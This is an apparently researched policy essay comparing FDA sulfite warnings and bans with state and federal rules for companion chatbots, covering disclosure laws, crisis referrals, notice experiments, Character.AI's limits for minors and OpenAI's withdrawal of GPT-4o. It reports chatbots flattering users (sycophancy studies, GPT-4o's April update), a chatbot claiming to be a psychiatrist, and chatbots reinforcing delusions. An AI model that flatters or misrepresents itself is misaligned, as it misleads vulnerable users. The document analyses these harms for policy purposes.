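Makers of packaged food must list sulfites as an ingredient if the food contains at least 10 parts per million. They must also state the sulfites' function, such as "preservative", but need not name the particular sulfite, according to Papazian. This applies even if the sulfites came from another ingredient. For loose food, such as raw shrimp at a fish counter or dried fruit in a barrel, the store manager must post the ingredients on the container or at the counter.

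The Treasury Department's alcohol regulators, not FDA, control most wine labels. Since 1987 they have required the words "Contains sulfites" on wine at or above the same 10 ppm threshold. Nearly all wine reaches it, partly because yeast produces some sulfite during fermentation. The statement doesn't give the amount, so bottles with 12 ppm and 300 ppm carry the same wording.

FDA's rule in the Federal Register (1986) requires the labels of prescription drugs containing sulfites to name the sulfite and warn that it "may cause allergic-type reactions", including life-threatening asthma attacks, "in certain susceptible people". The label must also state that sulfite sensitivity is probably uncommon in the general population and more frequent in people with asthma.

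FDA wrote this warning for doctors, hoping they would ask about sensitivity before prescribing. Consumer groups and state agencies wanted it to appear also on the package the pharmacist hands to the patient, but FDA refused. For over-the-counter drugs, FDA relied on manufacturers to list sulfites voluntarily, reasoning that buyers who knew they were sensitive would check the list.

FDA thought doctors needed more than an ingredient list because of the one drug reaction it had confirmed. According to Pink Sheet, the label listed the sulfite, but the health professional treating the patient overlooked it. Treating shoppers differently makes some sense, since a shopper looks for one familiar ingredient while a doctor has to remember every patient's allergies. But an ingredient list protects only shoppers who already know they are sensitive.

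FDA also tried not to warn too often. Gelatin capsules and starch tablets often contain traces of sulfite, and some commenters feared that most prescription drugs would end up with the warning and doctors would ignore it. FDA limited the warning to drugs whose makers had deliberately added sulfite. It set no minimum amount for these drugs because nobody knew how little could cause a reaction. It also decided against putting the warning in a box, since boxes lose their effect when too many drugs have them.

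Doctors inject epinephrine to stop severe allergic reactions, and manufacturers generally add sulfites to keep it potent. A doctor who followed the standard sulfite warning might withhold the injection from a patient who would die without it. FDA therefore wrote a separate statement for epinephrine, saying that the sulfite "should not deter administration of the drug" in an emergency.

### Why restaurants were left out

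FDA did not require restaurants to tell customers about sulfites in cooked food. Diners repeatedly asked for such a rule because waiters didn't know what the food contained or gave wrong answers. An FDA safety officer told Papazian that the agency expected diners to work it out, since someone who had seen sulfites on the label of a packaged food "should be able to deduce" that a restaurant's version would contain them too.

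This assumes that the restaurant dish has a packaged equivalent with the same ingredients, which French fries often don't. The potatoes that worried FDA had been peeled and treated before they reached the restaurant, but someone making fries at home usually starts with whole potatoes and has no ingredient list to learn from. The woman in Papazian's article who avoided wine and shrimp was already reasoning as FDA wanted, but this did not protect her from fries.

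### Four conditions for a label to work

A label protects a sensitive person if they know they are sensitive, see the label before exposure, understand it, and have an alternative. The table applies these conditions to three foods.

| Condition | Salad bar before the 1986 ban | French fries | Packaged dried fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows they are sensitive | Often not | Often not | Often not |
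| Sees the label in time | Only if the restaurant put up a sign | No | Yes, if the label is accurate |
| Understands it | Depends on the sign | There is nothing to read | Yes, if they know what sulfites are |
| Has an alternative | Yes, another dish | Yes, but no reason to choose it | Yes, untreated fruit |

Packaged fruit does well on everything except whether the person knows they are sensitive, which no food label can tell them. A restaurant sign would have improved the middle two rows for salad and fries, but not the first row.

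The panel that FDA hired to review sulfites at first preferred labels alone. But it concluded in its final report that more labelling "alone would not assure protection", according to the Los Angeles Times. A better label on packaged food would not have helped someone who reacted in a restaurant.

Even on packaged food, the label has to be accurate. A missing declaration is especially dangerous for people who read labels carefully, because they conclude that the food is safe.

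FDA's review of 1996 to 1999 found 59 recalls for undeclared sulfites, which is evidence that compliance was still incomplete a decade after the labelling rule. The count doesn't measure the extent of noncompliance, because it also depends on how many products inspectors tested. A year with more recalls may have had more thorough inspections.

### What chatbot laws require

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a notice that the user is talking to an AI system, and a protocol for detecting suicidal messages and referring the user to crisis services.

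The table gives the main variations, along with the equivalent European rule.

| Law | Notice that the chatbot is a machine | Response to suicidal messages | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | At the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every 3 hours | Reasonable efforts to detect them; referral to a service such as the 988 hotline | In force |
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human; always for known minors | Referral to a crisis service; the operator must publish its protocol | January 1, 2026 |
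| California, Adam's Law | For children, repeated in long conversations and in language that suits their age | Referral; for a credible and imminent threat, a parent alert or a direct helpline connection | July 1, 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | At the start and every 3 hours, or hourly for minors; the chatbot may not claim to be human | Referral to a crisis service | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Clear notice | Referral, then further intervention if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts | January 1, 2027 |
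| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Clear notice, unless it is obvious | Not covered by this article | August 2, 2026 |

New York's requirements come from two short sections of its business law, which the state senate publishes as *Notifications* (2025) and *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* calls California's first law the most limited and disclosure-focused of the three West Coast laws. During the six-month gap between California's old and new rules for minors, children in the state will get only the general notice, which depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled.

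There is no national rule yet. By August 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders, according to JCOTS.

Several states also bar operators from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional, and Colorado's law extends this to dietitians and lawyers. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot, "Emilie," that had introduced itself as a doctor of psychiatry. A banner reading "This is AI" does little good if the chatbot claims a medical degree, much as the word "fresh" on the sulfited salsa would have weakened the warning in an ingredient list.

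### Applying the conditions to AI warnings

Nearly everyone sees and understands the notice that a chatbot is a machine, but the notice doesn't identify a danger. A "Contains sulfites" label is useful to a reader who already knows that sulfites trigger her asthma. A man with bipolar disorder who reads "You are talking to an AI" learns nothing about how a sleepless week of conversation might harm him.

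California also requires companion chatbot operators to disclose that their product "may not be suitable for some minors". They must show this to all users, but the law does not set its form or timing, according to ZwillGen. The warning doesn't specify which minors, so a 15-year-old who reads it cannot tell whether she is one of them. Her parents may never open the app where it appears.

A crisis-line message comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because it appears just after the user has described the danger and offers someone else to talk to. Its main weakness is that it depends on a detector, which can miss delusions that a user describes cheerfully. Some states have widened their protocols to cover severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence towards others. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after seeing the message, Oregon's law requires the operator to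 use clinical best practices to decide what the chatbot does next.

From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The number will measure how often the referral message appeared, not how many people called. An operator whose detector became more sensitive would report more referrals even if no more people got help.

Under Adam's Law, the warning can go to a parent instead. The statute, as GovBuddy reproduces it, gives operators a choice when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although Lecher reported that they must alert parents. They can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this might put the child in serious danger, or they can quickly connect the child to a crisis helpline. An operator that chose the helpline must still notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that its chatbot's conversations led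 the child to serious self-harm or death.

System cards are documents that developers publish with a new model to describe how the model was tested and its known risks. They can run to more than a hundred pages, and few users read them before starting a conversation. Like the FDA's warnings on prescription drugs, they are written for professionals. But a doctor reads the drug warning on a patient's behalf and can choose another medicine, while no one does this for a person who downloads a chatbot at home. System cards are useful to researchers, journalists and companies choosing a model, but developers should not count them as a warning to users.

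### Experiments on AI notices

Researchers have begun testing whether these notices have any effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a political issue. A third saw no notice. Another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

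People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those who saw the AI label moved 13.1 points, so the label made practically no difference. About 98 percent of them remembered the label afterwards, but 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, already knew that they were talking to an AI. When people could also read the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

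Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied something nearer to the harm in the psychiatric cases. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict, over eight messages, with a version of GPT-4o that they had told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Participants saw one of three banners or none:

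| Banner | Trust in the chatbot | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| The same idea, plus a warning that it may agree with you when you are wrong | Lower | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Both, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | Lower | No detectable change | No detectable change |

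People who saw the stronger banners trusted the chatbot slightly less, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but it apparently influenced them just as much. They also felt as understood and cared for as everyone else. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. For the strongest banner, the confidence interval for the change in how right people felt ran from a fall of 0.20 standard deviations, which would still be a small effect, to a rise of 0.02.

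Notices may work when they tell people something new. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. In two randomised studies with 492 people, answers written by an AI created more closeness than answers written by humans, but only if the researchers labelled the AI as human. A truthful label matters to someone who would otherwise be deceived, but most users of a companion app knew it was an AI when they chose it.

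The sycophancy warning doesn't fit so well, because it does seem to be new information to users. In an experiment described in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), 71 percent of users did not notice sycophantic behaviour in the chatbots helping them solve problems. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues found in their experiment that telling people about sycophancy hardly affected their judgement. They suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

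The warnings also differed in how specific they were. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people what the chatbot would try to do in that particular conversation, whereas the sycophancy banners described what the chatbot "may" do. An equally specific sycophancy notice might tell a user that the chatbot had agreed with all of his last fifty messages. Neither team tested such a notice, and neither studied people in a psychiatric crisis or conversations lasting weeks.

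These results are awkward for legislators. In August 2026, JCOTS advised Virginia to require a notice, visible throughout the conversation, that the chatbot is not human. Ibrahim and colleagues had tested almost exactly that banner two months earlier and detected no effect. The best argument for the notice is that experiments with ordinary adults miss the people who need it. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some heavy users don't realise chatbots aren't real, and that UBC researchers think reminders could help. A notice is easy enough to provide that it is worth keeping for those users, as long as nobody treats it as protection for the rest.

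### Can reminders hurt isolated people?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could leave some of them worse off. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. A reminder may therefore encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment. For someone who has nobody else, it may also make the loneliness more painful. In extreme cases, a user may think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

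This was an opinion paper, and the two researchers did not measure how reminders affect isolated people. Some interviews and conversations support part of their argument. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, one participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else", though no banner had prompted her to think so. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people rated companion chatbots as less likable and less trustworthy when the chatbots mentioned being AI. This effect could weaken an unhealthy attachment or take away a comfort, depending on the user.

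The wording and timing of a reminder probably matter more than whether there is one. A separate bill published by the New York State Senate would have operators announce, in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, that the companion is a computer program and cannot feel human emotion. That would be harmless during a game of trivia but could be cruel three hours into a conversation about a bereavement, particularly if the announcement didn't suggest anyone else to talk to. In its statement for epinephrine, FDA dealt with a similar conflict by telling doctors what to do in an emergency. A chatbot that detects distress could likewise replace the scheduled reminder with an offer to contact a friend or a crisis line. Legislators could allow this with an exception to the timetable, and researchers could test both versions on lonely users who are not in crisis.

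### When the illness removes insight

Unlike someone who wheezes after a glass of wine and usually knows that something is wrong, a person becoming manic may feel better than ever. Psychosis can leave people unable to recognise that they are ill, so they may see no reason to think that a warning about delusions applies to them. *Technological folie à deux* links the danger to conditions that impair how people update their beliefs and test them against reality. Readers need those same abilities to weigh a warning as evidence. A man who believes that his chatbot has become conscious may even read "This chatbot is AI" as proof that the company is hiding the truth.

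*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that some people with mental illness may not realise that a chatbot cannot provide care in a crisis. That misunderstanding is easier to correct while the person is well.

The usual reply is that warnings also reach families and clinicians, who can still exercise judgement when the patient cannot. FDA relied on this reasoning for prescription drugs. It also mailed health professionals several articles about sulfite reactions in its *Drug Bulletin*, instead of trusting them to notice a new paragraph on the label. Clinicians would often have reason to use similar advice about chatbots. JCOTS cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 35 percent of psychologists had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* describes patients who bring chatbot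 advice and self-diagnoses to their appointments.

Current notices mostly appear on the user's screen, where relatives and psychiatrists won't see them. To reach them, a developer or health agency would have to write to them separately. A useful bulletin would describe the warning signs, such as staying up all night talking to a chatbot or suddenly claiming a great discovery, and name the chatbot features that seem to make matters worse. It would also suggest that clinicians ask every patient with a first psychotic episode about chatbot use. A patient who has recovered could agree with their family on what to do if the long conversations start again.

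However, families and clinicians can't act on chatbot use they don't know about. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist might have learned of her conversations with ChatGPT by asking about chatbots, but Rottenberg might have hidden them, as she hid her suicidal thoughts.

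## Restricting uses and withdrawing systems

A warning won't protect people if neither they nor those around them can see the danger coming. A regulator or developer then has to remove the danger, either through a use restriction, which bans some uses or users of a product that otherwise stays on the market, or by withdrawing the product from everyone. The FDA restricted the uses of sulfites in 1986, with partial success. AI companies have since restricted uses and users, and have withdrawn whole models.

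### The ban on raw produce

A July 1986 FDA rule ended the "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) status of sulfites on fruit and vegetables that businesses sell or serve raw, or present as fresh. The rule applied mainly to salad bars and supermarket displays. Commissioner Frank Young threatened violators with measures ranging from product seizures to court injunctions, according to the Los Angeles Times. Wine, dried fruit, shrimp and packaged foods could still contain sulfites.

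The case for an exemption was weakest for raw produce. Salad bars had no ingredient lists, and few diners would suspect that lettuce contained a preservative. Kitchen staff applied the sulfite powder themselves, so the dose could be high and varied between restaurants. Much of the sulfite on lettuce also stays unbound, which may make it more dangerous than the same amount in other foods. For most diners, the only benefit was lettuce that looked fresh for longer, which citric acid could also provide.

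CSPI, the consumer group seeking a total ban, said the rule fell far short. Its lawyer, Mitch Zeller, attributed only half of the confirmed deaths and 40 percent of the confirmed reactions to fresh produce. Potatoes, alcoholic drinks and seafood accounted for others. By his figures, even perfect compliance would not have prevented the deaths and reactions from sources other than fresh produce. This is good evidence that the danger went well beyond salad bars, but weaker evidence for a total ban, because a label can protect a wine drinker who knows she is sensitive.

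Grapes soon became a difficult case for the new limits. Growers fumigate them with sulfur dioxide to prevent mould, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates that treatment as a pesticide. In 1987 the EPA let treated grapes back on sale with tags or signs, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ban on Grapes With Sulfites Lifted*. Growers had complained that it was unfair to impose a rule in the middle of the harvest. Zeller called the change "an accident waiting to happen", and a grocers' trade group also doubted that placards and labels on bunches would alert customers.

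In 1988, FDA rejected calls to extend its sulfite ban to wine, packaged foods and restaurant meals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Declines to Expand Sulfite Limits*. The agency considered the remaining uses generally safe as long as food labels declared them. But cooked food in a restaurant has no label, so this condition didn't protect the people ordering it. FDA was trying to address the largest part of this problem with a separate rule on potatoes.

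### How the potato rule failed

In July 1986, Young said that restrictions on pre-cut potatoes would probably be ready in about a month. Processors peeled and cut these potatoes, treated them with sulfites and sold them mainly to restaurants. The Los Angeles Times reported that FDA decided to study the question further after strong industry lobbying. FDA did not publish even a proposal until December 1987, 17 months after Young's estimate. The proposal would have ended GRAS status for sulfites on these "fresh" potatoes (any that were not canned, frozen or dehydrated) when they reached consumers unpackaged and unlabelled.

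The processors had a trade association that existed only to represent them on this issue. It told FDA that a ban would put the whole industry out of business, and that better labels and lower sulfite levels would be enough. By March 1990, FDA knew of four people who had died after eating treated potatoes. It issued the ban on March 15, effective April 16.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described what followed in *Hanover Potato Products, Inc. v. Shalala* (1993). On March 23 the processors asked for the administrative record, the file of evidence behind the rule. FDA certified a record of 83 volumes but produced it slowly. The processors sued five days before the ban took effect, when they had received only part of the record.

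The district court at first refused to suspend the ban because it found no substantial evidence that FDA's reasoning was defective. When the processors asked the court to reconsider, FDA disclosed that the 83 volumes were not the true record and that staff were still assembling the real one. The new version had 42 volumes. FDA had never put 63 percent of it on public file, keeping those documents in the private offices of its food centre.

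On August 3, 1990, the district court ruled against FDA because of the missing documents. It held that FDA had broken its own regulation on public files, and that this alone was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for striking down an agency's decision. The court wrote that people who wanted to comment should not have to look for evidence "at various unspecified locations". It did not find that treated potatoes were safe, but it thought FDA might have decided differently if the public had been able to see and answer everything the agency relied on.

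FDA replied that the processors had never inspected the public file during the comment period, so the gaps in it could not have hurt them. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in 1993, when it ordered the government to pay the processors' legal fees. Anyone who had inspected the file would have seen a weak case for the ban, but could not have known that FDA had left documents out.

By then FDA had also lost its appeal. A three-judge panel agreed that the agency had broken its rules but would have let it defend the ban with the documents it had made public. The full court then reheard the case and split five to five, which left the district court's decision standing.

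FDA could have published the complete file, taken comments again and reissued the ban, and its lawyers argued in court as if it would. Instead it withdrew the rule in December 1994, and a use it had linked to four deaths stayed legal because of where the agency had kept its documents. FDA wrote in the withdrawal notice that it had "continuing concerns about the safety of this use" and was considering further action, but the sulfite entries in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) show no amendment after the withdrawal.

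### What a regulator would have to document

To make a restriction hold, an agency has to publish every study, case report and analysis it relies on when it proposes the rule. It should keep them in one indexed file so that an outsider can tell whether anything is missing. The file should also explain why milder measures would not be enough, since the affected companies will certainly suggest some, just as the potato processors suggested two.

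An agency restricting a chatbot would find this harder because much of its evidence would be private. It couldn't put a dead teenager's conversations in a public reading room without the family's consent, and the developer would call its own test results trade secrets. The agency could instead base the rule on tests that anyone with access to the model could repeat. It could publish the test conversations, the model version and the scoring method, and use the private transcripts only to decide what to test.

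The rule would also have to define what it restricts, which is harder for an AI system than for sodium bisulfite on potatoes. A rule that named GPT-4o would be obsolete once OpenAI replaced the model, and a rule against "manipulative" replies would lead to years of argument over what the word means. A rule against a measurable behaviour, such as discouraging users from contacting a doctor in more than a set share of test conversations, would still apply after the model was replaced.

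A company can restrict its own product in a day, without following these procedures. But its users have no file to inspect and no right to comment, and the company can reverse its decision just as quickly.

### Some uses, some users or everyone

Sulfites in any of the foods and drugs that the FDA considered could kill a sensitive person, so three considerations other than severity explain why the agency treated these products differently.

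| Use of sulfites | Could a sensitive person avoid it? | What would others lose? | Was there a replacement? | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw produce | Rarely, without a label | Fresh-looking salad | Yes, citric acid | Ban |
| Peeled potatoes for restaurants | Rarely, without a label | Convenience, and perhaps an industry | Restaurants could peel their own | Ban, later void |
| Packaged food | Yes, if they knew they were sensitive | Longer shelf life | Depends on the food | Label |
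| Injected epinephrine | Not in an emergency | A life-saving drug | No generally suitable one | Warning that urges doctors to use it anyway |

The last two columns interact. A ban does little harm if people can replace what they lose with something safe, but it may achieve nothing if the replacement is just as harmful.

A rough calculation can compare the options. Let H be the total harm a product does to sensitive people and B its total benefit to everyone. Suppose a restriction removes a share h of the harm and a share b of the benefit. If a share m of the sensitive people it affects move to a substitute that is k times as dangerous, the restriction does more good than harm when:

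h × H × (1 − m × k) > b × B

A hypothetical chatbot has a million users, and each gets 1 unit of benefit. One percent are sensitive, and each of those suffers 50 units of harm on average. Total harm (H) is then 500,000 units, and total benefit (B) is 1,000,000. The table assumes at first that nobody moves to a substitute.

| Option | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the chatbot | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | −500,000 |
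| Bar sensitive users, with a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly bars 5% of the rest | 400,000 | 57,500 | 342,500 |
| Remove a feature that causes 90% of the harm and 10% of the benefit | 450,000 | 100,000 | 350,000 |

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what each option depends on. If the detector catches only 20 percent of sensitive users, the gain from barring them falls to 48,500. An attempt to bar people prone to psychosis would likely have a similar result, because many of them have no diagnosis. Removing a feature avoids the need to identify sensitive users, but the developer has to know which feature causes the harm.

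Withdrawal looks bad here because every user loses the entire benefit. If the developer can replace the chatbot with a safe one that provides 95 percent of the benefit, users lose only 50,000 units of benefit and withdrawal produces a net gain of 450,000, the best result of any option. Software companies can often make such a replacement, unlike potato processors.

Any of these options can also fail if users switch to substitutes. If half of the sensitive users (m = 0.5) move to a rival product that is twice as dangerous (k = 2), m × k equals 1 and the restriction does not reduce total harm.

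### Character.AI and users under 18

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of chatbot characters, most of them made by other users. By late 2025 it faced several lawsuits from families, including Megan Garcia's. It had already tried parental controls and stricter filters. On October 29, 2025, the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower that limit in steps, according to Fortune (2025).

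This restricted one use for one group of users. Minors could keep their accounts and make videos, stories and streams with the characters, but could no longer have open-ended conversations with them. Character.AI then introduced "Stories", in which a teenager picks characters and a genre and makes choices within a structured plot. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that the company promised not to reuse sensitive material from old chats, and that safety advocates were unconvinced. The format takes away much of what users valued, but in principle it also removes much of the danger, since a user who can only choose between plot options has little room to confide a suicide plan.

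The restriction depends on knowing who is under 18. Previously, users only had to enter a date of birth, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that they could easily give a false one. Character.AI announced a new age-assurance system along with the restriction. Child safety advocates praised the restriction, but the planned age checks immediately raised questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

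*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, gives the doubts some support. It calls enforcement of the age limits weak and reports anecdotally that minors still get in, though anecdotes can't establish how many. It also cites reports of teenagers using the service for as long as seven hours a day, and people that attached to a product have a strong reason to lie about their age.

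Researchers who studied how teenagers used the characters write in Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* that the ban stopped creative, playful and emotionally expressive experiments as well as dangerous conversations. Stories may replace some of the play, but it is a poorer substitute for using a character to rehearse telling a parent something difficult.

### GPT-4o is withdrawn, restored and retired

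OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on August 7, 2025, the day it released GPT-5. It had already withdrawn the model's unusually flattering April update, but many users still loved GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI presented the change mainly as an upgrade that spared people from choosing among models, not as a safety measure.

Many users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some had built their work around it, and others described losing a friend or partner. Altman promised within about a day to bring it back for paying subscribers. He later wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before retiring GPT-4o permanently.

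When GPT-4o returned as a paid option, users with no preference between models got GPT-5 by default, which made the average user safer. Many of the people who paid to keep GPT-4o were those most attached to it. If attachment goes with vulnerability, as some of the research suggests, the paid option concentrated exposure among the people most likely to be harmed. But people who pay for a particular model have also made a clearer choice than people who get it by default.

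OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on January 29, 2026, and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that is hundreds of thousands of people, and they had about two weeks to prepare. OpenAI initially left versions of the model available to developers through its programming interface, so a determined user could still reach it through another company's app.

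Unlike FDA, which explained its concerns in the potato rule, the company never published a safety case for either removal. It is therefore unclear how far concern for vulnerable users, rather than cost or product design, determined the timing.

### Switching models during a conversation

In September 2025, between GPT-4o's return and retirement, OpenAI also took the narrower step of routing sensitive conversations to other models. Software examines each message, and if it detects signs such as acute distress, a model that OpenAI considers safer writes the reply, even if the user has chosen GPT-4o. Later messages can go back to the chosen model.

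Routing, like the raw-produce ban, removes a product from the situations where it is most dangerous and leaves it available elsewhere. It doesn't require OpenAI to decide who is mentally ill, and a mistaken switch does little harm.

Paying customers who noticed the switches nevertheless complained that OpenAI was replacing the model they had chosen without telling them, sometimes over ordinary emotional remarks. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. This disclosure is limited, since users have to suspect a switch before asking. A visible notice would be more honest, though someone in distress might take it as a rejection.

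A router that checks one message at a time may miss a delusion that develops over weeks. If the replacement model reads the whole conversation before it replies, the first model's earlier agreement with the delusion can influence it too. Users who dislike the replacement model can also learn which words trigger the switch and avoid them.

### State limits on AI therapy

Some states restrict what a chatbot may be used for instead of who may use it. Hogan Lovells lists California, Illinois, Nevada and Utah among the states that limit or prohibit mental health services provided by anyone without a licence, though the laws differ considerably.

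Illinois has the strictest of the four state laws. Its August 2025 law reserves therapy for licensed professionals and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as preparing notes, but they may not let it conduct therapy or make treatment decisions independently. Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI that provides mental health care or claiming that their products can provide it. California targets chatbots that imply they hold a health care licence. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires disclosure and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

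Like device law, these laws depend heavily on how a company presents its product. The Illinois law clearly covers a start-up that advertises an AI therapist in the state, but it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that isn't marketed for therapy, even if thousands of residents regularly discuss their depression with it. After the law passed, some therapy apps blocked users in Illinois, while ChatGPT stayed available.

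This protects people only if the therapy app was more dangerous than the product they use instead. If the app was a chatbot with a reassuring name and no clinical evidence, its users are better off without the false promise of treatment. If clinicians had designed and tested it, the law may have moved people from a carefully made product to a less carefully made one. The Illinois approach would work better if the state let developers qualify a product with evidence from a trial, as the FDA does for medical devices, instead of excluding AI from therapy whatever its results.

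### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered safeguards for minors and a ban on companion chatbots for them, but had enacted neither by mid-September 2026. The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, by 267 to 117 on June 29. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the act omits a general legal obligation to protect young users from harm (a "duty of care"), which senators consider essential.

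The Senate's GUARD Act goes much further. It would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit minors to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30. Medill (2026) reported that it would also require every chatbot to verify its users' ages. Adults would then have to prove their age even to ask for a recipe.

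Two other senators, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, took a different approach in the SAFE KIDS Act, which they introduced in June. The bill emphasises safety, privacy and parents' control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

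*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate negotiators' plan to impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its exceptions, the plan could cancel existing state restrictions before any federal agency had replaced them.

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed S 9051, which would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

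### Errors in age checks

Enforcing any ban on use by minors requires a way to estimate age. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users from their behaviour and account details. This avoids asking every user for identification, but it sometimes mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. Misclassified adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

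Research on teenagers' posts gives an idea of the scale. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used a language model to pick out Reddit posts that 13- to 17-year-olds had probably written. In a test on 1,000 posts, it caught 74 percent of those labelled as teenagers' posts, and its other published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6 percent of the rest. Applied to a platform with a million users, 5 percent of them minors, those error rates would give:

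| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as minors | 37,000 | 15,200 |
| Treated as adults | 13,000 | 934,800 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 |

The platform would miss 13,000 minors and restrict 15,200 adults. A company with months of conversations should do better than a classifier given one post. But the Reddit users had no reason to disguise their age, and the researchers had no proof of their ages.

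Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Checking identity documents is more accurate, but some adults don't have them, and people may be unwilling to attach their legal name to a conversation about suicide. A child can also use a parent's account after the parent has passed the check.

### Other ways around a restriction

Users who lose one chatbot can usually find another within minutes. Character.AI's restriction did not apply to its competitors, and a teenager it turns away may switch to a service with no age check or crisis protocol. A careful company can therefore lose customers to less careful competitors. Restaurants had the same problem with lettuce until FDA's ban applied to all of them, which is the best argument for legal restrictions over voluntary ones. State laws have a similar gap because they apply only within the state, and users can easily get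 around them with software that disguises their location.

Open-weight models create a more permanent problem because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download and run. A developer that later discovers a danger can remove the files from its website and warn the companies it knows are using them, but it can't delete the copies others have downloaded. If FDA asked shops to pull a batch of apricots, people would eventually eat or throw away the rest, whereas copies of a model can remain usable indefinitely. Regulators could still restrict the apps and hosting companies that offer the model, which would reach most people who lack the skill or equipment to run it at home.

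For this reason, developers need stronger evidence of safety before they publish weights than before they release a hosted chatbot. A developer can release a hosted model with some uncertainty about its safety because it can restrict the model later. With open weights, most of that protection depends on companies the developer doesn't control.

### Distress after losing a system

Withdrawing a system can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Namvarpour and colleagues studied Reddit posts by users of companion chatbots and found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. Users described these feelings alongside platform changes and service interruptions. The posts show that users can experience a model change as the loss of a relationship, but they can't show how common such grief is because they came from people who chose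 to write about their relationships with chatbots.

Doctors usually take patients off a drug that causes dependence by reducing the dose gradually. Character.AI partly did this by shrinking its daily limit, though it gave teenagers less than four weeks. OpenAI gave no warning in August 2025. Gradual withdrawal prolongs exposure, so it suits a product that slowly causes dependence but makes very little sense for one that is giving people instructions for suicide.

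Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control and export what an AI companion remembers, and giving technical and emotional help to people who leave. Exporting a history could comfort someone who is grieving, but it could also let someone experiencing a delusion continue the same conversation in another chatbot. A developer could let most users export everything but offer human support first to those whose conversations show signs of a crisis.

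### Should many people lose a benefit to protect a few?

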